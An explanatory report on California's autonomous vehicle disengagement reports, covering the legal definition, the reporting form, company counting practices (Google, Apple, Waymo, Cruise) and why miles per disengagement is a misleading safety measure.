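# California's Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports as a Misleading Measure of Safety

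## What California required companies to report

From 2014 until California adopted new rules in April 2026, companies that tested autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads had to file annual disengagement reports with its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Autonomous vehicles have a computer system that can drive without a person's active control. Companies had to report how often a failure or a danger had interrupted automated driving, which is called a disengagement, and how many miles their vehicles had driven in that mode. The DMV published the reports every year. Journalists, advocacy groups and some of the companies then divided the miles by the disengagements and used the result, "miles per disengagement", as a safety score.

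Whether the filings could support such a score depends on what companies had to report, and those requirements are hard to understand without knowing how a test drive works.

### Test drives and permits

In most tests, a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel while the system drives. The system detects other road users, plans maneuvers, steers, brakes and accelerates, which engineers collectively call the dynamic driving task. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) required the safety driver, whom it called the "test driver," to be either controlling the vehicle or actively monitoring it and able to take control immediately. Candidates had to have held a driver's license for three years, have at most one violation point, have had no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and have gone ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. Companies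 also had to train their safety drivers in the limits of the particular system and in recovering from hazardous situations.

A takeover is any switch of control from the system to a human. Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, such as when a shift ends or the car has to go back to the depot. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, wrote in its filing for 2016 that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, which came to many thousands of times a year. Waymo considered the vast majority of these switches routine.

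The California DMV issues permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. Under either testing permit, a company's employees, contractors or designees run the vehicles to assess and validate the technology. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them. In driverless testing, nobody has to sit in the vehicle, and a remote operator monitors it over a communication link. A deployment permit allows a company to sell or lease the vehicles to the public, or to charge for rides.

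At the start of 2025, 31 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, six had permits to test without one, and three had permits to deploy, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). In the previous reporting year, test vehicles drove 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without one. Companies had to report disengagements only under the two testing permits.

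### The definition in section 227.50

The duty stood in section 227.50 of Title 13 of the state's regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations. From the day a company received a testing permit, it had to keep data on every disengagement. The term covered a deactivation of autonomous mode in any of these situations:

- "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected";
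- safe operation of the vehicle requires the safety driver to switch off autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control";
- in a driverless vehicle, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires someone to deactivate the technology.

Under this definition, whether a company must report a takeover depends on the reason for it. The company must report a disengagement if the safety driver takes the wheel because the car is drifting toward a cyclist, but not if the driver takes it to park at the depot. The DMV made this distinction deliberately, explaining in a passage quoted in Waymo's filing that the wording would keep manufacturers from reporting "each common or routine disengagement".

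A precautionary takeover, in which the safety driver steps in out of caution and the system might have coped by itself, falls between those two cases. The section contains no test for whether safe operation did "require" such a takeover, so each company had to decide for itself. The section also refers to a failure that "is detected" without specifying who or what must detect it. It could be the car's own diagnostics, the person at the wheel, or an engineer reading the logs afterward.

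The DMV's public summaries described disengagements more loosely than the regulation did. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a California DMV press release of February 20, described them as occasions when the safety driver took control because of a technology failure "or other concern". That wording suggests that the data include every cautious takeover, but under the regulation, companies had to report such a takeover only if safety required the driver to take control immediately.

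The same release cites the rule as section 227.56, but the disengagement rule that companies followed in those last years was section 227.50. According to the history notes in the California Code of Regulations, the rule took effect on September 16, 2014 as section 227.46 and became 227.50 on April 1, 2018. A draft that the California DMV (2025) issued in April 2025 moved it to 227.56. In the text that the state finally adopted, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, section 227.50 covers demands for a hearing, and 227.56 covers a new report on system failures that replaced disengagement reporting.

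### The calendar and the form

The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and companies' reports were due on January 1. The DMV usually released them in late January or February, so the oldest data was about fourteen months old when the public saw it.

A company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to November 30 of the following year. The California DMV (2019) said in a February 2019 release that companies that had received a permit in 2018 would first report by January 1, 2020. The first report would therefore cover almost 23 months for a company that received its permit in early January 2018, and 11 months for one that received it in late December. Both reports would have appeared alongside the twelve-month reports of older permit holders, and the public would have learned nothing about the newer companies' early testing until then.

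Companies reported on a form numbered OL 311R, which the California DMV titled *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020). Its main part has one row for each disengagement. An invented example shows what a row held:

| Field on the form | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Date | March 14, 2025 |
| Vehicle identification number | The test car's 17-character number |
| Vehicle is capable of operating without a driver | No |
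| Driver present | Yes |
| Disengagement initiated by | Test driver |
| Location | Street |
| Description of facts causing disengagement | Car began a left turn across the path of an oncoming van after misjudging the van's speed. Test driver braked and steered back into the lane. Dry road, daylight, moderate traffic. |

The company classified the location as an interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility. It identified the initiator of the disengagement as the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. The description had to cover factors such as weather, road surface, traffic, construction and collisions, in language plain enough for a non-technical person to understand what had triggered the event. Companies could attach further details.

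The form's second table had one row per vehicle, where the company entered the vehicle's disengagements for the year and the miles it drove in autonomous mode on public roads each month from December to November. The row for the invented car above might show three disengagements, no miles in December, when the car was in the workshop, a few hundred miles each month after that, and an annual total of 4,800.

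The reports contained more information than most people who quoted them ever used, but they had gaps that matter for any calculation. The form has no field for the time of day, the vehicle's speed, the software version or how serious the danger was. The April 2025 draft would have added the time, the exact coordinates and the software version. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for their miles, so readers could count the disengagements on freeways but couldn't tell from the form how many miles the vehicles had driven there.

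Companies reported collisions on a separate form, due within ten days of the event. A company could therefore report few disengagements and many collisions in the same year, or the reverse, and a reader would need both sets of documents to find out.

### What the reports left out

The reporting requirement covered testing on public roads in California, including public parking garages, which the regulations treated as public roads. It did not cover driving on private test tracks or in other states, so a company that did most of its road testing in Arizona or Texas reported only the part done in California.

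The reports to the DMV also excluded the miles and failures from simulations, in which developers test their software in virtual traffic.

Another exclusion depends on the system's level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human must supervise constantly and remains responsible for the driving. Level 3 is the first level at which the system does all the driving while it is engaged. The human may stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. If something goes wrong there, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system has no such limits on where and when it can drive.

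California required disengagement reports only for vehicles at Level 3 and above. A prototype with Level 4 technology counted as Level 4 even if a safety driver supervised it constantly. A company testing a Level 2 system did not have to file a report, however often its drivers had to correct the car.

Companies also did not have to report disengagements that happened while driving under a deployment permit. A company with both testing and deployment permits had to report a disengagement on a test run but not on a paid trip, even with the same model of car on the same street. This exemption mattered more as companies moved from testing to commercial service, because many of their miles no longer appeared in the data.

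Before the 2026 rules, California did not allow anyone to test autonomous motorcycles or autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on its roads, so the reports did not cover motorcycles or heavy trucks.

Companies reported about 500,000 miles of autonomous test driving in the 2017 reporting year, about 2 million in 2018, nearly 4.5 million in 2024 and more than 9 million in 2025. Twenty companies held testing permits but did no testing on public roads in the 2024 reporting year.

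### Miles per disengagement

The figure that made the reports famous appears nowhere on the form. Companies filed counts and miles, and readers did the division:

miles per disengagement = miles driven in autonomous mode ÷ reported disengagements

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog calculated miles per disengagement in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, reported 157,561 autonomous miles and 244 disengagements for the 2025 reporting year, or 646 miles per disengagement. That is equivalent to a disengagement rate of about 1.55 per thousand miles. Waymo had 3,346,709 miles and 174 disengagements, or 19,234 miles per disengagement. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, had 60,682 miles per disengagement, based on only 20 disengagements. The figure can't be calculated for a company that reports no disengagements,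 because that would require dividing by zero.

The group's title shows how easily the number can be misread. Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements does not rule out runs of more than 700 miles. If the disengagements had occurred at random along the road, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than that. The group also wrote of miles "without human intervention", but the count excludes every takeover that a company judged routine.

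The DMV did not want the reports used to compare companies. In its February 2026 release, at the end of the program, it described them as giving insight into each permit holder's operations and "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The agency had used almost the same words in January 2025, and its 2019 release went further, warning against drawing "broad conclusions on technological capabilities" from the reports. But the DMV had every company fill in the same form for the same year and then published the results together, which made the companies easy to compare.

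### Whether a permit depended on the rate

Under the 2022 rules, no DMV permit depended on a disengagement rate. To test with a safety driver, a company needed qualified drivers and $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. It also had to have tested under controlled conditions and reasonably concluded from those tests that testing on public roads was safe. To renew the permit every two years, the company submitted an application and paid a fee. For driverless testing, the company had to certify, among other things, that the technology met Level 4 or 5 and that the vehicle had a working link to a remote operator. It also had to give the police and other emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle.

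Companies applying to deploy their vehicles did not have to include disengagements in the required summary of their testing, even though the rate would seem most relevant when the DMV was judging whether a system was ready for the public. The summary had to state the total test miles, the methods used to validate the system, and the number and causes of collisions that had injured someone or done more than $1,000 of damage to one person's property. The DMV had to approve a complete application if the company had done enough testing "to satisfy the department" that the vehicles were safe.

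Companies had to file the report, and the California DMV could suspend a testing permit for any breach of the testing rules. It used that power at least once, when it announced that it was suspending one company for failing to file, in its release on the 2023 filings, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*.

Officials may still have considered the numbers, because the DMV's permit standards were broad enough to let them take a series of alarming disengagements into account. The DMV could refuse or suspend a testing permit if it found an "unreasonable risk to the public", and it could immediately suspend a deployment permit if it concluded from the vehicles' performance that they were unsafe. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023) explains that the California Public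 Utilities Commission also has permitting authority, under its own rules.

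## How companies decided which takeovers to count

Whether a company counted a takeover under California's definition depended on how its engineers set up the software, how it trained its safety drivers, what the drivers wrote down afterward, and how its office staff interpreted section 227.50. Two honest companies could differ on any of these and so count similar takeovers differently.

### From the road to the form

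Imagine a test car approaching a crosswalk. A cyclist is about to cross, and the car has not yet begun to slow down.

The software may end autonomous driving by itself if its internal checks detect a problem, such as a sensor dropping out. Engineers decide how severe an anomaly must be to trigger this, and they can change the threshold with any software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists such changes among the reasons to be careful with trends in the filings. A car with a sensitive threshold disengages more often than one that keeps driving through small errors, but it may well be the safer car.

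If the checks find nothing wrong, the safety driver has perhaps a second to decide whether to brake, and will mostly follow the company's training. Google told its drivers to take over whenever anything dangerous was happening on the road, whether or not the car had caused it. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had once worked on Google's car, described this policy in Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016). He thought it was right, since nobody should leave a car in autonomous mode to find out how it handles a group of jaywalking schoolchildren. Another company might prefer its drivers to wait half a second longer, because its engineers learn more if the car gets a chance to brake. Its drivers might then take over less often than Google's, even with the same car in the same situations.

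Drivers under the same policy also differ from one another, and the filings contain no information about them. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* lists the drivers' attitude to risk among the missing facts that could matter.

Staff at Nvidia, which develops self-driving software, must fill in a survey after every disengagement, according to *Developing IncidentUI* (2023). They enter the reason for the takeover, the car's position, and how uncomfortable its movements were.

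Drivers can misremember a takeover. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put 40 people in a driving simulator and switched off the automation at 55 or 65 miles per hour. Seventy-eight percent first steered and accelerated instead of braking, and about a third of them later remembered braking. All but one participant believed they had stayed in their lane, although the car had drifted out of it in 69 percent of cases. The participants were ordinary drivers, and trained safety drivers probably do better. Still, a company that relies on the driver's memory may describe an event differently from one that checks the recording.

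A test in Germany shows how much a check of the recordings can change. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*, drove a converted Volkswagen van for 236 kilometers (147 miles) through city, rural and highway traffic and had 30 takeovers. An expert then went through the data and put each takeover into one of five classes:

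- a critical failure, where an accident was highly probable without the driver;
- a temporary error from which the system would probably have recovered;
- a breach of traffic rules without immediate danger;
- a deadlock, where the car had stopped safely but could not find a way to continue;
- a "false positive", where the driver stepped in although the car was driving safely and legally.

Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. In five of those, the car was approaching an object it had detected, but the driver apparently did not trust the car to react. At least eight others were deadlocks, mostly behind parked vehicles.

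The team counted all 30 events, or one every 4.9 miles. Without the six false positives, the rate would be one every 6.1 miles. A company might also drop the eight deadlocks, arguing that a stationary car rarely needs anyone to take "immediate manual control", which would make it one every 9.2 miles. None of these choices is obviously dishonest. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their classes depend on the annotator's judgment. They also expect fewer needless takeovers if the car shows its driver more clearly how confident it is, which would improve the rate without changing how the car drives.

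Suppose the safety driver in the crosswalk example braked, and the recording shows that the car had detected the cyclist and would have started braking three tenths of a second later. An engineer judging by the recording would say that safe operation did not "require" the takeover, because the car would have stopped, while one judging by what the driver could know at the time would say that it did, because waiting to find out would have been reckless. The regulation's wording allows both readings, so one company could report the takeover and another could leave it out.

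As early as 2018, Favarò, Eurich and Nader analyzed the filings from 2014 to 2017 in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*. They described the data as "fragmented" and found "several shortcomings" in the regulations. Seegert and colleagues cite that paper on the inconsistency of the reporting, and cite Skokan and Mareček's *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) on the ambiguity of the legal definition.

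The DMV pressed companies to explain the takeovers they had reported. After the 2017 filings, eight companies, including Waymo, GM Cruise and Zoox, had to clarify vague entries, according to Consumer Watchdog. The group complained that Waymo had given reasons such as "unwanted maneuver" and "perception discrepancies" without saying what they meant. But clarifying the reported takeovers could not reveal the ones a company had left out. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found some of those omissions by matching the annual filings from 2015 to 2019 with companies' collision reports, which included disengagements missing from the filings.

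### Google's first report

Google's first filing covered September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on California's public roads. The company reported 341 disengagements, of which 272 were failures the software detected and 69 were takeovers safety drivers made for safety reasons.

Google did not publish the total number of takeovers, most of which it considered inconsequential. Templeton wrote that drivers took over for breaks and trips back to base, when they reached a road that the car couldn't handle or that Google wasn't testing on, and when they suspected that a situation might become risky. Leaving out the breaks and trips is easy to defend, but leaving out takeovers based on suspicion is harder to justify, because Google had to separate those caused by a driver's nerves from those caused by real mistakes by the car.

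The software largely determined which takeovers counted among the 272 detected failures, because these were cases where it had found an anomaly that could affect safety and immediately handed control to the driver. Templeton counted 80 "software discrepancies" and 39 hardware problems among them. The most common kind was a "perception discrepancy", which Google did not explain. He pointed out that these events did not generally lead to simulated contacts. He presumed that in a finished car, a simpler backup system would take over after such a fault.

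When a driver took over, Google's engineers could replay the scene in a simulator, using the car's record of its own movements and those of the road users around it. They removed the driver's intervention and let the software continue to see whether the car would have hit anything. Google calculated that it probably would not have in 56 of the 69 cases. *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, a Guardian article reposted by Consumer Watchdog, gives Google's reason for reporting those 56 anyway. The company had found behavior that could cause a contact in other circumstances, such as misreading traffic lights, failing to yield to pedestrians and cyclists, or breaking traffic laws.

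In the other 13 cases, the simulated car hit something. Two of these contacts involved traffic cones. Google attributed three of the 13 to somebody else's reckless driving and blamed its own car for the other ten, which it believed a human driver could reasonably have avoided.

The replay is a better basis for a decision than a driver's impression, but engineers have to assume how other people would have reacted if the car had kept going. The recording only shows how the cyclist and the van behind the car reacted while a human was braking. Whether the simulation ends in a collision may depend on whether the engineers assume the van driver would have swerved. Google built the simulator, chose the assumptions and published only the results. Consumer Watchdog asked it to release its video and technical data from the incidents as well, which would have let outsiders check at least some of its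 judgments.

Depending on which of Google's events one counts, the same 424,331 miles give very different rates:

| Events counted | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---:|---:|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | about 1,240 |
| Failures detected by the software | 272 | about 1,560 |
| Safety drivers' takeovers for safety | 69 | about 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | about 32,600 |

The highest figure is 26 times the lowest. Counting only the ten contacts that Google blamed on its own car would raise the highest figure to about 42,400 miles. Google's report was unusually informative because it included enough detail for all of these calculations. If the company had decided that safety "required" a takeover only when a simulation showed contact, it could have left out the other 56 takeovers, and readers could not have noticed.

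Google, later Waymo, kept using simulations this way. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, write that Waymo disregards a disengagement if the simulation shows that nothing bad would have happened. How many takeovers that removes depends on what the company considers bad. In the first report, a takeover still counted if the simulation showed bad behavior without any contact.

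Other companies sorted their takeovers differently in that first year. Delphi, a car parts maker, reported 405 disengagements in 16,600 miles, but Templeton concluded from its breakdown that only a few were system problems. Nissan reported 106 in 1,485 miles and seemed to him to be reporting the more serious ones, as Google did. Tesla reported none, and Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, note that Tesla supplied no other data either. Templeton presumed that Tesla did not regard its cars as having a fully autonomous mode. If so, Tesla reported zero because it thought the rule did not cover its cars, and the figure does not measure how well they drove.

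### Apple's two definitions

Apple began testing in California in April 2017 and objected to the reporting rule almost at once. In a letter to the DMV that month, Apple (2017) argued that companies were reporting inconsistently and that the resulting media coverage had confused the public. (Waymo, Ford, Uber, Toyota and Tesla also sent comments on the DMV's draft rules, as Fortune's *Apple and Tesla Ask California to Change Proposed Self-Driving Car Test Rules* (2017) reported.) Apple wanted a disengagement to mean an unexpected event or failure that requires the safety driver to take control "in order to prevent a crash or traffic violation". It asked the DMV to exclude five kinds of event:

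- takeovers at known limits of the system, such as a construction zone where the driver has been trained to steer;
- software and sensor errors that do not affect safe operation;
- discretionary decisions by the driver, for example because another vehicle seems to be approaching too fast;
- tests that are meant to end in a disengagement;
- the end of a test.

Apple's last two exclusions are uncontroversial. The other three would probably have removed many of Google's 272 detected failures, along with any of the 69 safety takeovers that had prevented neither a crash nor a traffic violation.

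Apple also objected to a proposed requirement to describe the incident that would have happened without the disengagement, because this "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred". That is a fair criticism of Google's replay, but it also applies to Apple's own definition. Deciding whether a takeover prevented a crash, or whether a driver's choice was discretionary, requires a judgment about what the car would have done next. Under Apple's proposal, companies would still have made that judgment but would not have had to write it down.

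The DMV did not put Apple's definition into the regulation, but Apple adopted something close to it for its own reporting in mid-2018. It explained the change in a letter dated December 21, 2018, which accompanied its first disengagement report. Jamie Waydo, Apple's senior director of autonomous systems engineering, signed the letter, and AppleInsider reported its contents.

Until June 2018, Apple counted nearly every takeover. Its drivers had to make a "manual takeover" whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle, and any other time they thought it necessary. In a "software disengagement", the system found a problem in its own perception, motion planning, controls or communications and returned control to the driver. Apple called this early reporting "over-inclusive", and the California DMV later complained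 of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" under the old rule.

From July on, Apple disclosed only "important disengagements", which it defined as those that might have led to a safety-related event or a violation of the rules of the road. Two of the 28 it disclosed were collisions in which other drivers hit Apple's cars.

| Period | Autonomous miles | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
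| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements | about 0.3 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 important disengagements | about 2,005 |
| Both periods added together | 80,739 | 76,585 of all kinds | about 1.1 |

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* reports that eleven companies other than Apple together filed 5,326 disengagements between September 2014 and January 2017. Apple's early count was more than fourteen times that total, in under 25,000 miles.

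The press mostly reported the figure in the table's bottom row, or one close to it. AppleInsider gave 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which is one every 1.15 miles, and MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* gave one every 1.1 miles. (The letter's totals work out at about 949 per 1,000 miles, so AppleInsider's figure probably covers a slightly different period.) The combined figure mixes two ways of counting. Almost all of its events come from the months when Apple counted everything, while 70 percent of its miles come from the months when Apple counted only what it considered important. If Apple had switched definitions a few months earlier or later, the average would have been very different, even with the same driving.

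Some of the change from 0.3 to 2,005 miles may have been real improvement, but the figures don't show how much, because Apple gave no count of important disengagements for the early period and no count of all takeovers for the later one. Apple drove about 11,000 miles a month in the second period, up from about 1,700 in the first, and a company that expands its testing that fast has probably also changed its software and its routes.

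Improvement in the car can hardly explain most of the drop in Apple's reported disengagement rate. If the car had been equally good in both periods, Apple would have had about 12 important disengagements in its first 24,604 miles, and its new definition would have excluded the other 76,545 or so. If the early car was a hundred times worse, about 1,230 were important, which is still fewer than one in sixty. For improvement to explain the whole change, all 76,557 early events would have had to be important, including each time a driver took the wheel at a construction zone because company policy required it.

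Apple would not necessarily rank much better if other companies used similar thresholds, as MacRumors said it would. The other companies' counts would also fall under Apple's new definition, so Apple's rank would depend on how much each company's count fell.

### What the descriptions recorded

The count depends heavily on how a company defines a disengagement. If readers could tell from the written descriptions on the form what had gone wrong in each case, they could discard the trivial events and compare the rest.

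Khan and colleagues, working for the US Department of Transportation, collected every distinct description of a disengagement's cause from all the filings for 2022 and 2023, which reported 8,216 and 6,562 disengagements respectively. They read each description, assigned it to a category, and counted how many times it appeared.

Companies used only 542 distinct descriptions in the two years, each an average of 27 times. Bosch, which first appeared in the 2023 data, supplied 137 of that year's 304 descriptions. The DMV had not given companies a list of causes to choose from. According to Khan and colleagues, safety drivers wrote the descriptions in response to prompts from their employers, which varied widely in detail between companies. Some prompts also changed from one year to the next.

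The researchers sorted the causes into six categories that correspond to the jobs an automated driving system has to do, and a seventh for causes outside the system:

| Category | What went wrong | Share of reports with a known cause |
|---|---|---:|
| Prediction | The system misjudged what another road user would do | 24% |
| Planning | It chose a poor path or failed to yield | 21% |
| Perception | It missed or misread an object, lane or signal | 17% |
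| System | Hardware or software failed | 17% |
| Control | It steered, braked or accelerated badly | 11% |
| Localization | It had the wrong position or a wrong map | 9% |
| Outside the system | For example, another vehicle made an illegal maneuver | 1% |

Under these headings they listed 38 more specific problems and warned that most describe what the system did poorly, not the root cause. For instance, a report that the car misjudged a pedestrian does not show whether a sensor, the training data or a line of code caused the error.

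Each cause's share of disengagements also depends on which companies counted takeovers generously. Apple submitted 73 percent of all the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023. Khan and colleagues attributed about a quarter of Apple's 2022 reports to prediction, or roughly 1,500 of the 1,534 prediction reports from all companies. In 2023 they attributed 60 percent of Apple's reports to prediction, or about 1,900 of 1,980. Prediction was therefore the leading cause of disengagements in California almost entirely because of Apple's reports. Between the two years, planning fell from 30 percent of all reports to 9 percent, while prediction rose from 19 to 30 percent. Apple's cars may have become better at planning and worse at prediction, but Khan and colleagues also mention changes in companies' descriptions as a reason for such shifts.

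Better analysis of the reports doesn't correct for companies' choices about which takeovers to file. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a machine-learning program to group the 2023 descriptions by similarity and then labeled the groups by hand. The size of each group still depends on how many takeovers each company chose to file. Khan and colleagues tested whether a language model could sort the descriptions. Given examples from 2022, the model agreed with the human category for 95 percent of the 2023 reports but for at most 78 percent of the distinct descriptions. It scored higher on the reports because companies had reused the same sentences so often.

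Boggs, Arvin and Khattak ran into the same difficulty in an earlier study, which Khan and colleagues summarize. They started with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and discarded about 147,000 from two testers, mainly because those companies had described every takeover by a driver simply as "operator takeover". Further exclusions left 5,731. Their conclusions about causes therefore rest on less than 4 percent of the record, and on the companies that had written more informative entries.

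Humans initiated 86 percent of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 filings. Khan and colleagues write that in many of these cases safety drivers acted out of an abundance of caution, on instructions to disengage if they had any doubt. The figure is therefore not the share of failures that the software missed. The form records who ended autonomous driving, so a driver who prevented a collision and one who merely felt uneasy are both entered as "test driver".

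### Comparing a company with itself

Companies and some researchers reasonably argue that even if Waymo and Apple count different things, a falling rate at either company would show that its cars were getting better, as long as it kept the same definition.

Waymo (2017) cited its second report as "one indication" of progress. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the company had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in the 2016 reporting year, or one every 5,128 miles. The year before, it had one every 1,244 miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 511 disengagements in 2016, a difference far too large to be chance. The setting was also fairly stable, since Waymo did most of this driving on ordinary streets in and around Mountain View. If Waymo defined a disengagement the same way in both years, its cars had very probably become more reliable.

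Even then, a car can become more reliable in some ways and not in others. In Google's first report, the distance between detected failures grew almost sevenfold, from about 785 miles to about 5,300. Simulated contacts became about eleven times rarer, going from 8 in some 53,000 miles in 2014 to 5 in some 370,000 miles in 2015. But the 69 takeovers for safety did not become rarer. Templeton concluded that their rate was rising because 29 of them fell in the last five months. At Google's average monthly mileage for 2015, that would be one every 5,800 miles, compared with one every 6,400 before, a small difference that could easily be chance. A single rate for all 341 events would have hidden that the cars improved a lot on two of these measures and hardly at all on the third.

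Even if the definition of a disengagement stays constant, the counts can change when safety drivers behave differently. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, describes an analysis of the filings from 2014 to 2019 in which disengagements by the system became less common while those by drivers increased slightly. Thomas Wagner of DEKRA suggests that drivers may have trusted the technology less, or may have learned its limits through experience. The second explanation would mean that the cars looked worse because the drivers had improved. Drivers can also grow so used to a car that they fail to intervene when they should, which makes the car look better.

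Companies also change their definitions. Apple wrote in 2018 that it expected to focus its future reports on important disengagements. In late 2018, it reported one disengagement every 2,005 miles. At that rate, the 5,982 disengagements it reported for 2022 would have taken about 12 million miles of driving, more than all the companies testing in California drove combined in 2023, a record year. It seems much more likely that Apple had gone back to counting more of its takeovers than that its cars had become far worse.

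A statistical model can't correct for a change in what a company counts unless the modeler knows about it. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) models how often disengagements occurred at four companies over the 24 months from December 2017. A similar model of Apple's figures for the same months would have shown a very large improvement in July 2018. Readers knew the reason only because Apple had explained it in a letter. The DMV's form had no field for a company's definition, its instructions to drivers or its software's thresholds, so a company could change any of them without recording the change in the data.

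Skokan and Mareček seem about right to conclude that falling reported disengagements and growing mileage suggest the technology improved, but that inconsistent reporting keeps the trend from being a definitive measure of progress. A single company's figures are of some use if the company documents how it counted and shows that it kept to the same method. Even then, the numbers may not fall steadily every year. Chris Urmson, who directed Google's project at the time of its first report, warned of this because Google kept sending its cars into more difficult weather and traffic.

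## How routes, test purposes and missing miles changed the rate

Urmson's warning about harder weather and traffic matters even more when comparing companies. Even if every company had counted takeovers the same way, they would still have divided those counts by very different kinds of miles.

Exposure is the amount and kind of driving in which a reportable event could have occurred. A mile on an empty suburban road may contain one stop sign and no other road users, while a mile in central San Francisco may contain ten intersections, a double-parked van, several cyclists and a few hundred pedestrians, any of which can cause a software error or lead the safety driver to take over. Each counted as one mile in the total on the DMV's form.

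### A better car with a worse score

Suppose two hypothetical companies each drive a million miles in a year. Company A drives 90 percent of its miles in the city, and Company B drives 90 percent of its miles in the suburbs.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suburban miles | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Miles per disengagement in suburbs | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Suburban disengagements | 10 | 100 |
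| City miles | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Miles per disengagement in the city | 1,000 | 800 |
| City disengagements | 900 | 125 |
| All disengagements | 910 | 225 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | about 1,100 | about 4,400 |

A's cars do better than B's in both the suburbs and the city, yet B's overall score is four times as high. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A difference that holds within every group can reverse in the combined totals if the groups make up different shares of each total.

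The reversal is easier to follow with the disengagement rate than with its inverse, because a company's overall rate is simply an average of its rates on each kind of road, weighted by how much it drives there:

overall rate = (city share × city rate) + (suburban share × suburban rate)

A's rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91 disengagements per thousand miles. B's is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.225. Nearly all of A's disengagements happen in the city, where B drives only a tenth of its miles.

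If both companies split their miles evenly between city and suburbs, A would score about 1,800 miles per disengagement and B about 1,500, which ranks them correctly. If A reversed its original split and drove 90 percent of its miles in the suburbs, its score would rise to about 5,300 with no change to the car.

The ranking reverses like this only if one kind of road is much harder than the other and the companies divide their driving between the two very differently. A reader of the California filings couldn't check either condition, because the form didn't break miles down by type of road. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that six of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017 happened on highways, but couldn't say how many of Waymo's miles were driven there. The form's road categories were also coarse, with "street" covering both a quiet road in Mountain View and the middle of San Francisco.

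### Cruise in San Francisco, Waymo in the suburbs

Of the two companies with the most test miles in California, General Motors' Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, while Waymo tested mainly in the suburbs of Silicon Valley.

| Reporting year | Company | Autonomous miles in California | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | Waymo | 352,545 | 5,596 |
| 2017 | Cruise | 131,676 | 1,254 |
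| 2018 | Waymo | 1,271,587 | 11,017 |
| 2018 | Cruise | 447,621 | 5,205 |

According to *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018), Cruise told the DMV that it had driven more than 125,000 of its 2017 miles, or about 95 percent, in San Francisco. Waymo (2016) wrote only that "the vast majority" of its driving was around Mountain View, and for 2017 the company mentioned city streets, local neighborhoods and freeways without giving shares. In 2018, Cruise still did most of its testing in San Francisco, while Waymo still tested mainly in the suburbs but was expanding into the city, according to *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019).

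Waymo's 2017 score was about 4.5 times Cruise's. If a mile in San Francisco produced 4.5 times as many disengagements as a mile in Mountain View, the two companies' cars would have been about equally good. If it produced ten times as many, as in the invented example, Cruise's would have been better. Nobody outside the companies knew the real ratio. Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise, complained that other companies kept to easier suburban streets, according to Claims Journal (2018). He also said that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about as much as an hour in the suburbs. But he was talking about how much engineers learn, which is only related to how often a car gets into trouble, and he had an interest in making the city sound hard.

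Cruise's disengagement rate also changed so much during 2017 that the annual average doesn't describe any part of the year well. Bigelow reports 30 disengagements in 11,839 miles for the first three months, or one every 395 miles, and 12 in 62,689 miles for the last three, or one every 5,224. Easier roads can't explain much of the drop, because Cruise drove nearly all of the later miles in San Francisco. By the end of the year, its rate there was almost as low as Waymo's rate for the whole year, which came mostly from suburban driving.

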